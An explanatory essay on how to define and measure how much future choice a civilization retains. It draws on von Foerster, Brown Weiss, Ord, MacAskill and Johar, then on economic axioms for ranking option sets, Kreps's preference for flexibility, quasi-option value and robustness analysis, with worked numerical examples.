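# Defining and measuring how much future choice a civilization retains

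## What it means for a civilization to keep its options open

A civilization keeps its options open by acting so that many different long-run futures remain achievable. This idea appeals even to people who disagree about which future is best. For example, someone who hopes for a world federation and someone who hopes for a thousand independent states can both want to avoid a decision this decade that permanently settles the matter.

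People who agree that a civilization should keep its options open can mean different things. One may mean that humanity should not use up its resources, another that no single government should control the world, and a third that legislators should be able to repeal laws easily. A policy can serve one of these aims and damage another. Anyone who wants to know whether a civilization has more choice than it had a century ago therefore needs to say what they are counting, and the writers who developed the idea counted different things.

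### Where the idea came from

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian physicist who helped found cybernetics (the study of systems that steer themselves by feedback), gave an early statement of the idea of keeping options open. He ended his April 1973 lecture, *On Constructing a Reality*, with what he called the ethical imperative: "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." Most of the lecture is about the nervous system. Von Foerster argued that a living organism is autonomous because it regulates its own regulation, and that anyone who alone decides how to act is responsible for the act. He then imagined a man who believes that only he is real, but whose imagined world contains people who resemble him and could each make the same claim. Von Foerster conceded that no proof can refute the man, who is free to accept the others as autonomous or refuse. If he accepts them, reality becomes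 something they share. Von Foerster then stated the imperative without defining a choice or saying whose choices should increase.

Von Foerster returned to the imperative in a Paris address, *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (1991). He said some questions, such as whether a long number is divisible by two, are already answered by the rules of the framework in which people ask them. People are free to decide only the questions that have no such answer, such as how the universe began, and this freedom makes them responsible for what they decide. He complained about politicians who say they had no choice, and about hierarchies in which everybody was only following instructions. On this reading, the imperative is partly a rule against building such excuses into institutions.

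He also came to prefer stating the rule in the first person. His *Anthology of Principles Propositions Theorems Roadsigns Definitions Postulates Aphorisms etc* (1995) gives "I always act so as to increase the number of choices" as the better form, which fits his view that ethics concerns what I shall do, while "thou shalt" belongs to moral codes. The rule is hard to apply to a civilization, which has no first person to adopt it and in which one group's gain in choices is often another's loss. Counting choices is also a problem, because a shop with forty brands of toothpaste offers many choices that hardly matter. According to *Happy 105th Birthday Heinz* (2016), a tribute to him, by "choices" he meant viable and appropriate alternatives for the situation at hand, not arbitrary ones. That reading is sensible, but somebody has to judge what is viable and appropriate.

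Edith Brown Weiss, an international lawyer, gave the idea a legal form in *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989). In her own summary of the theory, in *Sharing Water Resources with Future Generations*, each generation is both a beneficiary and a trustee of the planet, and therefore has duties to conserve options, quality and access. Conserving options means maintaining the diversity of the resource base. A monoculture is vulnerable to a change in climate, but she held that an ecosystem with maximal diversity can become unstable, so the duty covers the components of diversity that make the system most robust. The account of her theory in *Sustaining Our Water Resources* (1993) extends the duty to cultural resources. It forbids a generation only from "unduly" restricting its successors' options, which implies that every generation restricts them somewhat.

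One of Brown Weiss's tests for her principles was that they should not require anyone to predict what later generations will value, which explains much of the idea's appeal. A trustee who does not know whether the heirs will want to farm or build can still leave them clean water. But the principle concerns inputs such as water and seeds, so a generation could inherit every aquifer and seed bank intact and also inherit a government it cannot remove.

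Toby Ord, a moral philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered whole futures rather than resources. In a 2019 talk on his book *The Precipice*, he described an existential catastrophe as the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. Extinction was only one of his examples. In a "world in ruins", civilization has collapsed and can never recover. In a "world in chains", a totalitarian regime rules everyone and perpetuates itself. In both, people survive but can never escape a narrow range of bad futures.

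Ord proposes that humanity first reach existential security, a condition in which the risk of such catastrophes is low and stays low. Next comes the long reflection, an unhurried period in which people work out which futures are best, which are feasible and how to reach them. Only then should humanity set about achieving its potential. Safety comes first because humanity might not otherwise survive long enough to finish the reflection. Ord put the risk over the coming century at roughly one in six. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of surviving a thousand-year reflection would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%. At a risk of one in a million per century, he noted, humanity would have about a million centuries on average before a catastrophe.

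The philosopher William MacAskill, who had promoted the long reflection with Ord, later treated it as one possible version of a wider concept, "viatopia". He introduced viatopia briefly in *Better Futures* (2025) and defined it at more length in Forethought's *Viatopia* (January 2026). A viatopia is a society that has not yet reached one of the best possible futures, and may not know what such a future would look like, but is heading towards one. MacAskill contrasted this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal end state and aim for it, but their descendants have usually found the ideal repellent. "Protopians", a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which MacAskill thinks is inadequate when superintelligent AI brings many huge problems at once and someone has to rank them.

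MacAskill's provisional list of conditions that would let a society steer its future includes preserved optionality, "so a wide variety of futures remain possible". The other conditions are that people can reflect on their values, that better arguments win over time in deliberation, that decision procedures help people realise what they value, and that the arrangements are stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. This stability is in tension with preserved optionality, because an arrangement that nobody can easily overturn itself limits future choice. MacAskill also treats open options as a means. They matter because we do not know which future to aim for, and a society that did know would have less reason to make sacrifices to keep them open.

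### Continuity and plural futures

Indy Johar, an architect and co-founder of the design organisation Dark Matter Labs, treats optionality as the goal itself. He presented the idea in a talk on 27 January 2026, *Civilizational Optioneering*, and argued for it at length in an essay for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. By civilizational optionality he means the degrees of freedom a civilization retains to respond to unforeseen shocks, which are different from, and larger than, the set of choices available today.

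Johar's central contrast is between continuity and plural futures. A civilization could keep its institutions, technologies, elites and archives but lose every alternative way of developing, which would leave it with almost no optionality. Johar objects that longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, is concerned only with continuity. In the talk he called its aim the minimal viable continuity of civilization, which need not include all of the people now alive.

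The contrast is useful, but the charge does not fit Ord or MacAskill well. Ord's world in chains is a civilization that continues without plural futures, and he counts it as a catastrophe on a par with extinction. MacAskill wrote *Better Futures* to argue that survival is not enough. Johar differs from them on whether plural futures are worth having for their own sake or because one of them might lead to a good future.

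Johar argues that the loss of optionality "approaches an effectively infinite downside" because nobody can list the possible futures, so nobody can know what is lost when some of them close. He adds that efficiency, stability or continuity alone cannot make up for this loss.

Taken literally, a rule that counts every closed future as an infinite loss makes decisions impossible, because every act closes some future. If a city's budget for the decade can fund either a metro or hospitals, building one closes the futures with the other, and building neither closes both sets. All three choices then carry the same infinite loss, and subtracting one infinity from another gives no answer. Weighting the losses by probability does not help, because one millionth of an infinite loss is still infinite. A policy with a tiny chance of closing a future therefore scores no better than one that is certain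 to close it.

The reasoning also has a gap, because a loss from a set of futures can be finite even if nobody can enumerate the set. A one-metre ruler has too many points to list, yet sawing off the last ten centimetres removes exactly a tenth of its length. Not knowing how much we have lost justifies a wide margin of error around the estimate, but not calling the loss infinite.

A defender could treat only total collapse as an infinite loss and rank acts first by how likely they are to lead to it, using everything else to break ties. But then reducing the probability of collapse by one part in a trillion would outweigh ending poverty, and there would be no measure for decisions that close off only some options, which are most of what governments decide. Alternatively, "infinite" may just be emphasis for "very large", in which case the objection no longer applies, but the claim that nothing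 can compensate for the loss must be dropped too.

Johar himself needs finite comparisons. Later in the essay he proposes to rank investments by their "optionality delta", the amount by which each expands future possibilities, and to judge closures by their speed, irreversibility and tendency to set off further closures. These all come in degrees, but he gives no unit or formula for any of them, and he insists that the definition of optionality must stay open to revision.

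### Options, reachable futures and usable options

Here, an option is a future that some feasible sequence of decisions would bring about. An option set is all the options open to a particular decision-maker at a given time. A parliament and a central bank in the same country have different option sets, and both change from year to year.

A reachable future is a state the world could still get to from its present one, whether or not anyone is likely to aim for it. Nobody has to choose it, so a world struck by an undetected asteroid is a reachable future but not an option for anyone. A usable option is narrower than a reachable future or an option, because those in charge must be able to recognise it, agree on it and bring it about.

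Each of the three conditions can fail separately, and Brown Weiss's cases from resource policy illustrate all of them. Producers burned off natural gas from helium-bearing deposits before anyone recognised the helium's value, so nobody saw that a future with a larger reserve was possible. Countries downstream on a shared river may lose their fresh water because trying to renegotiate its allocation could cause serious conflict, so everyone can see the remedy but they cannot agree on it. Regions that drain an aquifer which does not refill have other sources of water in theory, but not at an acceptable cost. Two civilizations could therefore face the same reachable futures but differ greatly in how many of them they could use.

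### Four components

"Keeping options open" covers at least four properties of a civilization. The first is the range of futures it can still reach. The second is how reversible its institutions are, meaning how likely they are to be undone and how quickly and easily that could happen. The third is the diversity of its decision-makers, measured by how many people or bodies decide independently of one another. The fourth is its capacity for course correction, the ability to notice that a policy is failing, decide to change it, and change it. A civilization can have any one of these properties without the other three, as an invented example for each shows.

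A civilization can have many reachable futures but lack the other features that keep its options open. For example, a rich empire with advanced science, empty land and plentiful energy could develop in hundreds of directions. But one monarch rules it, abolishing any of its hereditary offices would take a civil war, and courtiers hide every failure from the throne.

A civilization can have reversible institutions and still have few options. For example, a few thousand survivors might live in something like Ord's "world in ruins," governed by one council that can easily repeal any rule at its next meeting. The council keeps no records, so it never notices that its planting rules are exhausting the soil. The ruined land also supports hardly any other way of life.

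*Diverse decision-makers alone.* A hundred sovereign cities share a depleted planet and a falling water table. Perpetual treaties fix how much water each city pumps, and only a unanimous vote can amend them. Each city makes its own decisions, but no institution measures the shared supply, and no city could save it by acting alone.

*Course correction alone.* A ship is on a voyage of several centuries to the only planet it has enough fuel to reach. One command governs under a charter that nobody aboard can change. Instruments test the air and water every hour, and when a reading drifts, the command adjusts the rations or the repair schedule the same day.

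Although these cases show that the four properties are distinct, the properties affect one another in real societies. A government that can easily repeal a law will correct mistakes sooner. Merging many governments into one might also speed up correction, but it would certainly reduce the number of independent decision-makers. Johar sees the link as very tight. In his talk, he listed shared decision-making capacity among the foundations of optionality, alongside soil, water and energy, because a society that cannot perceive its situation and decide together cannot manage the risks it faces.

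### The two-policy example

Even the first component, the range of reachable futures, is hard to define precisely. For example, suppose a civilization must choose between two policies, P and Q. Each leads to one of several end states, which are long-run conditions in which the civilization remains.

| Policy | End states | Chance of each |
|---|---|---|
| P | Six variants of one world regime, which differ only in who holds office | 12.5% |
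| P | Two distinct federal orders | 12.5% |
| Q | One end state | 97% |
| Q | Three other end states | 1% |

Policy P can lead to eight end states, all equally likely. Policy Q can lead to four, each clearly different from the others. The policies differ in how many end states they can lead to, how similar those end states are, and how evenly probability is spread among them.

The example leaves out which end states are good, because people should be able to assess how much choice a policy preserves before deciding which future is best. It also leaves out what produces the percentages. Under Q, the three unlikely end states might be options that the civilization could choose but probably won't, or accidents that it has no control over.

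## Ranking sets of options by how much choice they offer

Economists have studied a small version of the problem that policies P and Q raise by asking when one menu gives a person more freedom of choice than another. A menu (economists usually say "opportunity set") is a list of alternatives from which the person will take exactly one. The standard view in economics is that a menu is worth as much as the best option on it, so a diner who always orders the fish loses nothing when the restaurant removes every other dish. Since the 1980s, economists who think the diner does lose something have tried to derive another ranking from axioms, simple requirements that any sensible ranking should meet.

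### Three axioms that lead to counting

The best-known attempt is by two economists, Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*. In the usual notation, {x, y} is a menu with the options x and y, and A ∪ {x} is menu A with x added. A ≽ B means that menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B, A ≻ B that it offers more, and A ~ B that the two offer the same. The axioms are:

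1. Indifference between no-choice situations: any two menus with a single option offer the same freedom, whatever the options are. For all x and y, {x} ~ {y}.
2. Simple expansion monotonicity: a menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them. For all distinct x and y, {x, y} ≻ {x}.
3. Independence: adding the same new option to two menus does not change how they compare. If x is on neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}.

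Only one ranking of finite menus satisfies all three of these harmless-looking conditions and is also transitive (if A offers at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C). It orders menus by their number of options, so A ≽ B exactly when A has at least as many options as B.

The survey *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) gives the full proof, but a small case shows how it works. Suppose the menus are {a, b} and {c, d}, which share no options. The first axiom gives {a} ~ {c}, and by the third axiom, adding b to both gives {a, b} ~ {b, c}. The first axiom also gives {b} ~ {d}, and adding c to both gives {b, c} ~ {c, d}. By transitivity, {a, b} ~ {c, d}. Swapping options one at a time like this shows that any two menus of the same size offer the same freedom. For menus of different sizes, the second axiom gives {a, b} ≻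 {a}. Adding c to both gives {a, b, c} ≻ {a, c}, so every menu of three offers more freedom than every menu of two, and the same step works for larger menus.

In their own summary, Pattanaik and Xu call the result "the naive principle of simply counting the number of available options", and Barberà and colleagues list them among the many people who found counting too naive. The theorem is useful because it shows that anyone who rejects counting must also reject at least one of the axioms or give up transitivity.

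The third axiom counts near-duplicate options as fully distinct. *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity* (Bervoets and Gravel, 2006) gives an example. Suppose one traveller can reach a city only in a blue car and another only by train. Both can reasonably be said to have no choice. If each is then also offered a red car, the third axiom implies that they are still equally free, even though the first can choose only the colour of the car and the second can choose how to travel.

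### Options worth having

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, objected to the first axiom. In an example that Barberà and colleagues quote, he wants to walk home from the office. In one case he is allowed only to hop home on one leg, and in the other he is allowed only to walk normally. Both menus have one option, so by the axiom they offer equal freedom. Sen thought it absurd to say he had as much "effective freedom" in the first case as in the second. The second axiom has a similar problem, since permission to hop hardly adds to the freedom of someone who is already allowed to walk.

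A defender of counting can reply that how much choice people have is separate from how much that choice is worth to them. Someone with a single pleasant option, for example, still has no choice. This reply is consistent, but it implies that nobody has a reason to prefer a larger menu just because it offers "more choice".

Sen's demand raises the question of whose preferences decide what is worth having. If the chooser's present preferences decide, it is hard to see why any dish but the best should matter, which is the view these economists wanted to escape. Present preferences are also a poor guide for a civilization that keeps its options open because, as MacAskill argued, it does not yet know which future to aim for.

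Jones and Sugden had proposed a way round this in 1982. On their proposal, a new option adds freedom if and only if some reasonable person in the chooser's position might strictly prefer it to everything else on the menu. But this contradicts the first axiom. If every reasonable person would rather walk than hop, adding walking to a menu of hopping increases freedom, so {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}. Adding hopping to a menu of walking does not, so {walk, hop} ~ {walk}. By the first axiom, {walk} ~ {hop}, so {walk, hop} offers both more freedom than {hop} and the same amount.

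In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu weaken the first axiom and count only essential options. An option is essential to a menu if removing it would reduce freedom. To compare two menus, they pool them and count how many of the options essential to the pool each menu contains.

They also show that this rule can rank sets in a circle. Suppose a commuter could have one of three sets of options: an express train that leaves every few minutes, a bus and a bicycle, or three slow trains at different hours. Nobody would take a slow train if the express were available, but otherwise each option would suit somebody. The slow trains beat the bus and bicycle by three to two, and the bus and bicycle beat the express by two to one. The express beats the slow trains by one to nil, because none of them is essential once the two sets are pooled.

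The result therefore depends heavily on which preferences count as reasonable. If the range is so wide that every option would be somebody's favourite, every option is essential and the rule becomes pure counting again. This happens when a civilization refuses to rule out any future values.

### Counting kinds of option

Another repair handles the red and blue cars without using preferences. Pattanaik and Xu (2000), in *On diversity and freedom of choice*, assume that any two options are either similar or dissimilar. They divide each menu into the fewest possible groups of options that are all similar to one another, then rank menus by the number of groups. A menu of a red car and a blue car has one group, so it ranks below a menu of a red car and a train, which has two.

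Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002), in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, illustrate the rule with three options, where x is similar to y and y is similar to z, but x and z are dissimilar. The three cannot all go in one group, so the full menu needs two, either {x, y} with {z} or {x} with {y, z}. The menu {x, z} also needs two groups, but {x, y} needs only one. Adding y to {x, z} therefore leaves the number of groups unchanged, while adding z to {x, y} raises it from one to two.

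Their example of political parties shows why this is often the right result. One country has four similar right-wing parties and a centrist one, and another has four similar left-wing parties and a centrist one. Each then gains a left-wing party similar to those in the second country. Both countries now have six parties, but if the centrists resemble neither side, the number of groups rises from two to three in the first country and stays at two in the second.

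The rule works less well when options differ by degree. If a government can set its top tax rate at 20% or 40%, and rates up to ten points apart count as similar, there are two groups. Adding a rate of 30% leaves the number at two, even if 30% is the compromise that most voters want. The menu {20%, 31%} also scores two, the same as {20%, 90%}. The cut-off between similar and dissimilar is a judgement, and there is probably no neutral way to group futures.

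### Distances and attributes

To measure the diversity of species, the economist Martin Weitzman replaced the yes-or-no judgement with a numerical distance between every pair. His definition is hard to calculate with, so Bossert and colleagues give a step-by-step procedure that, by their account, yields the same measure. Each step removes the option that is closest to another and records the distance between them. If several options tie, the procedure compares their distances to the next-nearest option, and so on. When only one option is left, the recorded distances are added up. Conservation biologists use related measures that draw on evolutionary trees.

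Their worked case has four options, x, y, z and w. The distances are 1 between x and z, 2 between x and y, x and w, and y and w, 3 between y and z, and 4 between z and w. Options x and z are the closest pair, and x is closer to its second-nearest option than z is, so x is removed first and adds 1 to the total. Removing y then adds 2. The distance between the remaining pair, z and w, adds 4, for a total of 7. Summing all six distances would have given 14, but would have counted the difference between x and the rest three times.

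On the tax menus, the compromise does count under this measure, since adding 30% to {20%, 40%} raises the score from 20 to 30. But {20%, 50%} also scores 30, so adding a middle rate counts exactly as much as raising the top rate by ten points, and it is hard to see why it should. Bervoets and Gravel make the more basic objection that nobody has the numbers the measure requires. Biologists would probably agree that a chimpanzee and a bee differ more than a trout and a salmon do, but not that they differ exactly twice as much.

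Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe start from attributes, such as being a mammal, instead of pairs. They give each attribute a weight, and the diversity of a set is the total weight of the attributes that at least one member has. A second mammal therefore adds nothing for being a mammal, but it may add something for being able to fly. The weights need the same precision as Weitzman's distances.

A score based on attributes can also miss combinations. Suppose the attributes are free, unfree, rich and poor, and a civilization can become either free and poor or unfree and rich. Its two futures already cover all four attributes. If it gains the chance to become both free and rich, its score does not change, although this may be the future that everyone wants. Whoever draws up the list can fix this by adding "free and rich" as a separate attribute, but only if they think of that combination.

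A measure can use only the order of the differences between options, without exact numbers. Bervoets and Gravel rank menus by their two most dissimilar options. In their example of ways to travel between two cities, walking and taking the train are the most dissimilar pair, so a menu with only these two ranks equal to one that also includes a car and a bicycle. They concede that this is counterintuitive and suggest breaking ties by the next most dissimilar pair. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, had earlier compared menus by the range of their options and looked for ways to settle conflicts between range and number. The difficulties may not be limited to any one proposal, since van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, examined several ways of making a freedom ranking sensitive to distance without using preferences and found that each led to an impossibility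 result.

### The two policies compared

These measures rank policies P and Q differently. P leaves open two federal orders and six world regimes that differ only in who holds office, while Q leaves open four distinct end states.

| Measure | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Number of end states | 8 | 4 |
| Number of similarity classes | 3 | 4 |
| Sum of distances | 25 | 30 |
| Sum of attribute weights | 38 | 44 |

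P offers more choice than Q if we count end states, since it has 8 and Q has 4. P also ranks higher in bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single out one end state, with 3 to Q's 2. Grouping similar end states reverses the ranking, because P's six variants become one class, which leaves P with 3 classes and Q with 4.

The other two rows need invented numbers. For the distances, suppose any two variants of the world regime are 1 apart and any other pair of end states is 10 apart. Under P, the procedure removes five of the variants, adding 1 for each, and then adds 10 twice for the three end states that remain, for a total of 25. Under Q, it adds 10 three times, for a total of 30. P would score higher than Q if the variants were more than 2 apart.

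The attributes here are kinds of political order, each with a weight of 10, and particular sets of office-holders, each with a weight of 1. If no two end states have the same set of office-holders, P has three kinds of order and eight sets of office-holders, and Q has four of each. Q therefore leads by 44 to 38, but raising the weight of each set of office-holders from 1 to 3 would put P ahead by 54 to 52.

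Q leads in three of the four rows, but these results are not independent evidence because all three depend on the judgement that it matters little who holds office. Someone living under the world regime might disagree with that judgement, particularly if one of the six possible rulers were a tyrant. None of the measures uses the probabilities, so Q leads even though it is 97% likely to end in one particular state.

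### How people rank menus

Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, tested which of these rules people actually use. They surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries, including Brazil, China, Japan, Turkey and the United States. Participants read about two otherwise identical men who had to spend four days in hospital after a low-risk operation and whose insurance plans offered different menus of hospitals. Each hospital had separate ratings for staff and comfort. In each of 15 comparisons, participants said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which plan was better overall. The researchers then matched each person's answers to the closest of 23 candidate rules, allowing for some random answers.

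About 68% of people ranked freedom using size-based rules, including 38% who simply counted the options. Only 11% followed rules based on the best option, and 3% followed rules based on what a reasonable person might prefer. Size-based rules were the most common in every country, with shares from 57% in Japan and China to 81% in Portugal.

Similarity made surprisingly little difference. When the researchers added a hospital almost identical to the two already on a menu, 73% of participants said the larger menu offered more freedom, compared with 75% when the added hospital was clearly different. There was more support for Sen's view that freedom depends on how good the options are. When participants compared a menu whose only option was a good hospital with one whose only option was a mediocre hospital, 55% saw equal freedom, as the first axiom requires, but 42% thought the better hospital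 gave more. Even a very bad hospital, rated 20% for staff and 30% for comfort, added freedom according to 55% of participants.

These answers are evidence of how people use the word "freedom", but a majority could still be using a poor measure. Participants nevertheless distinguished the amount of choice from its worth. When they judged which plan was better overall, only 16% followed size-based rules, and 37% followed rules based on the best option.

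The study also tested whether people value freedom for its own sake. It looked at cases where a participant thought one menu offered more freedom but its best hospital was no better than the best on the other menu. Someone who values choice only as a way to get the best option would have no reason to prefer the freer menu in these cases, yet participants chose it in 48% of them. They chose it in 27% of the cases where they thought its best hospital was worse. A wish to keep options open in case preferences change cannot explain all of this, because many participants favoured the larger menu when the extra hospital was worse on both ratings. The survey may have encouraged such answers, since it always asked about freedom before asking about the overall plan, and nobody had to live with the menu they chose. Still, the result somewhat supports Johar's view that plural futures are worth having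 in themselves, at least as a description of what many people value.

No menu in the survey had more than three hospitals, so near-duplicates could not distort the count by much, but they can distort a count of a civilization's possible futures without limit. If the world regime under P had 600 possible sets of office-holders instead of six, P's count would rise from 8 to 602, and P would still have 3 similarity classes. The survey doesn't show whether people who count hospitals would also accept a score of 602 to 4.

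The participants also received a finished list, but nobody can give a civilization a list of its futures. The number of items on any such list would depend on how finely someone described them. Many futures also shade into one another, as two societies with slightly different levels of inequality do, so their number may not be finite. Barberà and colleagues report that Pattanaik and Xu considered measuring volume instead for infinite menus. But volume also depends on which features of a future someone measures, and it can mislead about variety. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective* (2025) compares a set that may have infinitely many options with a set of three to argue that freedom depends on how diverse and valuable the options are, and that their quantity is a poor guide.

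Each hospital menu belonged to one man, who could have any hospital on it just by choosing. Few outcomes in a society can be secured by one person's choice alone. Barberà and colleagues give the example of two people who each own some goods and can trade. Each can be sure of having only the goods they started with, or less, because any other bundle depends on the other person agreeing. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) adapts counting to settings with several agents by counting, for each agent, only the outcomes that differ in a way relevant to that agent. This gives every member of a society a separate score, so scoring the civilization as a whole would require a further step.

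## What an open option is worth

A village with two clean wells is better off than a village with one clean well and nine poisoned ones. Counting options ranks the second village higher because it leaves out what each option is worth. Economists who study uncertainty instead ask how much a decision-maker should give up to keep an option open. The answer depends on what the decision-maker might learn before using it.

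### Not knowing what one will want

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), the economist David Kreps explained why a larger menu can be worth more to someone who will take only one item from it. He considered a person who picks a menu today and an item from it later. He assumed that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains, but he allowed two menus combined to be better than either alone. He also assumed that if adding some items to a menu does not improve it, adding them to a larger menu that contains it does not help either. He proved that such a person behaves as if uncertain about their own future tastes.

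Suppose a diner books a table for next week, with a 60% chance of wanting fish and a 40% chance of wanting steak. The dish she wants will be worth 10 to her and the other dish 5. A restaurant that serves only fish is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, one that serves only steak is worth 7, and one that serves both is worth 10 because she can order whichever she wants. A third dish that she would never like best adds nothing, and a second fish dish that she might slightly prefer adds a little. Adding near-duplicates therefore increases the number of dishes without increasing the menu's value much.

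This suits a civilization that keeps its options open because its values may change, but someone must specify which values it might come to hold. Kreps's method infers possible tastes from a person's choices among menus, but different lists of tastes can explain the same choices. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) enriches the menus so that the choices pin down an essentially unique list. It builds on a later reading of Kreps's model, in which the person has not foreseen everything that might happen. But a civilization does not make a consistent series of choices among menus, so nobody could infer its list this way.

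Dekel and colleagues also allowed for people who prefer a smaller menu, as a dieter might prefer a restaurant without desserts. A civilization can have similar reasons to close an option.

### The value of waiting

In 1974, two papers worked out the value of delaying an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began by criticizing studies of pollution damage for treating uncertain quantities as certain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

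Quasi-option value is the extra worth of delaying an irreversible decision because one will learn something before deciding. It needs three conditions:

- Irreversibility. If undoing the decision costs nothing, one can act now and correct any mistake later.
- Uncertainty. If everyone already knows how the decision will turn out, there is nothing to find out.
- Learning before the decision. If the information will arrive too late, waiting only postpones the gamble.

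Suppose a civilization is considering a permanent world constitution. Adopting it now brings an immediate benefit of 10. After that, it is equally likely to turn out well, which adds 20, or badly, which subtracts 40. Adopting it now is therefore worth 10 + ½ × 20 − ½ × 40 = 0. If the civilization waits, it gives up the immediate 10, but it can watch one region try the constitution and adopt it only if it works. Waiting is therefore worth ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10.

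The quasi-option value here is also 10. Someone who waits but learns nothing can do no better than 0 on average, because adopting the constitution later is worth −10 on average and never adopting it is worth 0. Someone who learns first gets the average of 20 and 0, which is 10. In symbols, if B is the uncertain later benefit and E means "the average of", the quasi-option value is E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that this quantity is never negative, because choosing after learning cannot be worse on average than choosing before.

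Real learning is imperfect. If the trial gives the right answer with probability a, adopting the constitution only after a favourable trial is worth ½ × 20a − ½ × 40(1 − a) = 30a − 20. This is 4 at 80% accuracy and zero at two-thirds. Below two-thirds, the civilization should not adopt the constitution even after a favourable trial, so in this example a long period of reflection has quasi-option value only if it tells the two cases apart with better than two-thirds accuracy.

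### Other meanings of option value

Economists use "option value" for two other quantities. Burton Weisbrod introduced one in 1964, when he observed that people might pay to keep a park open even if they may never visit it. Economists later defined it as the most a person would pay now to secure the use of something, minus the average benefit they expect from using it. Fisher notes that it depends on people's attitude to risk, can be negative, and does not involve learning over time.

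The other is the "real option" of Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), which treats the chance to invest like a financial option to buy a share. Suppose a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now and will sell for either $300 or $100 from next year, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, investing now brings an expected income worth $2,200 today, a net gain of $600. A firm that waits a year and invests only if the price rises has an even chance of gaining $1,700 next year, which is worth about $773 today. Being able to wait is therefore worth about $173.

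Fisher argued that Dixit and Pindyck's option value is equivalent to quasi-option value. Traeger's *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014) distinguishes them, defining quasi-option value as the value of learning given that one preserves, and Dixit and Pindyck's as the net value of preserving when one can learn. The two differ if the constitution's immediate benefit rises from 10 to 25. Adopting it now is then worth 15, and waiting is still worth 10. The quasi-option value stays at 10, but the net value of waiting is −5, so the civilization should adopt the constitution now. Fisher's derivation cancels terms that are equal only if waiting is the better first step both with and without learning, which is no longer true here.

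A positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting. It also cannot measure how much choice a civilization retains, because it is defined for a particular decision and changes with the stakes.

There are few estimates of quasi-option value, and they vary. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its manual on cost-benefit analysis, reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. In a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing now rather than waiting a year to learn more came to over 75% of what people would pay for the improvement.

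### Options that nobody can use

The constitution example assumes that a civilization that waits will still be able to decide. But a faction might become strong enough to impose the constitution whatever the trial shows. The civilization then goes without the initial 10 and still faces an average later loss of 10, so waiting is worth −10. If e is the chance of keeping control, waiting is worth 10e − 10(1 − e) = 20e − 10. Adopting the constitution now is worth 0, so waiting is better only if e exceeds one half.

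The value of waiting depends on the chance of keeping control if the constitution is bad. If it is good, losing control does no harm, because the civilization would have adopted it anyway. Suppose the civilization is certain to keep control if the constitution is good but has only a 40% chance if it is bad, because a would-be tyrant wants the bad one. Waiting is then worth 20 × 0.4 − 10 = −2. Using the average chance of control, 70%, would wrongly give a value of 4.

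*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenges a common argument against risking human extinction. That argument holds that people who are unsure whether humanity's future will be good should keep civilization going, because later generations could still end it but nobody could bring it back. The post objects that people in the worst futures are very unlikely to have the ability or the will to reflect together and end civilization, since a world whose people had both would probably not be so bad.

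The post quotes several earlier versions of the objection. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz thought most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents. They added that agents good enough to refrain from settling space for moral reasons would probably have settled it fairly well anyway. Anthony DiGiovanni described a failure that could happen without malice. If people settle space before they have reflected together, the distances between their civilizations could make coordination very hard. Lukas Gloor accepted the objection but thought option value still makes preventing extinction noticeably more important, partly because later people will know more and could still reduce some risks after careful reflection.

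The objection shows that survival alone does not keep a decision open, but not that keeping options open is pointless. One reader of the post complained in a comment that its title invites people to confuse the two claims. In the constitution example, each increase of ten percentage points in the chance of control in the bad case raises the value of waiting by 2, so the objection is a reason to protect that control. Another commenter raised a harder problem. Humanity might keep control, reflect carefully and still choose something the commenter would find horrifying, so keeping humanity's options open does not keep them open for each of its members.

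A measure of future choice should therefore count only usable options, not every reachable future. It should also test whether those options would work when people needed them. A constitution may let voters remove any ruler, but that option is usable only if they could remove one who was determined to stay.

### Counting the acceptable futures

Jonathan Rosenhead, an operational researcher, proposed a score that counts only options worth having and needs no probabilities. The idea goes back to *Robustness in Sequential Investment Decisions* (Gupta and Rosenhead, 1968), which studied a company choosing sites for new factories over several years. The best plan today may look poor by the time the later factories are built, so the paper recommended first steps that keep as many good plans open as possible. *Robustness Analysis* (Rosenhead, 2013) defines the robustness of a first commitment as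 the fraction of acceptable options at the end of the planning period that are compatible with it.

To apply the score to policies P and Q, someone has to say which end states are acceptable. Suppose five are acceptable, the two federal orders under P and three of the four end states under Q. P then scores 2/5 (0.4) and Q scores 3/5 (0.6).

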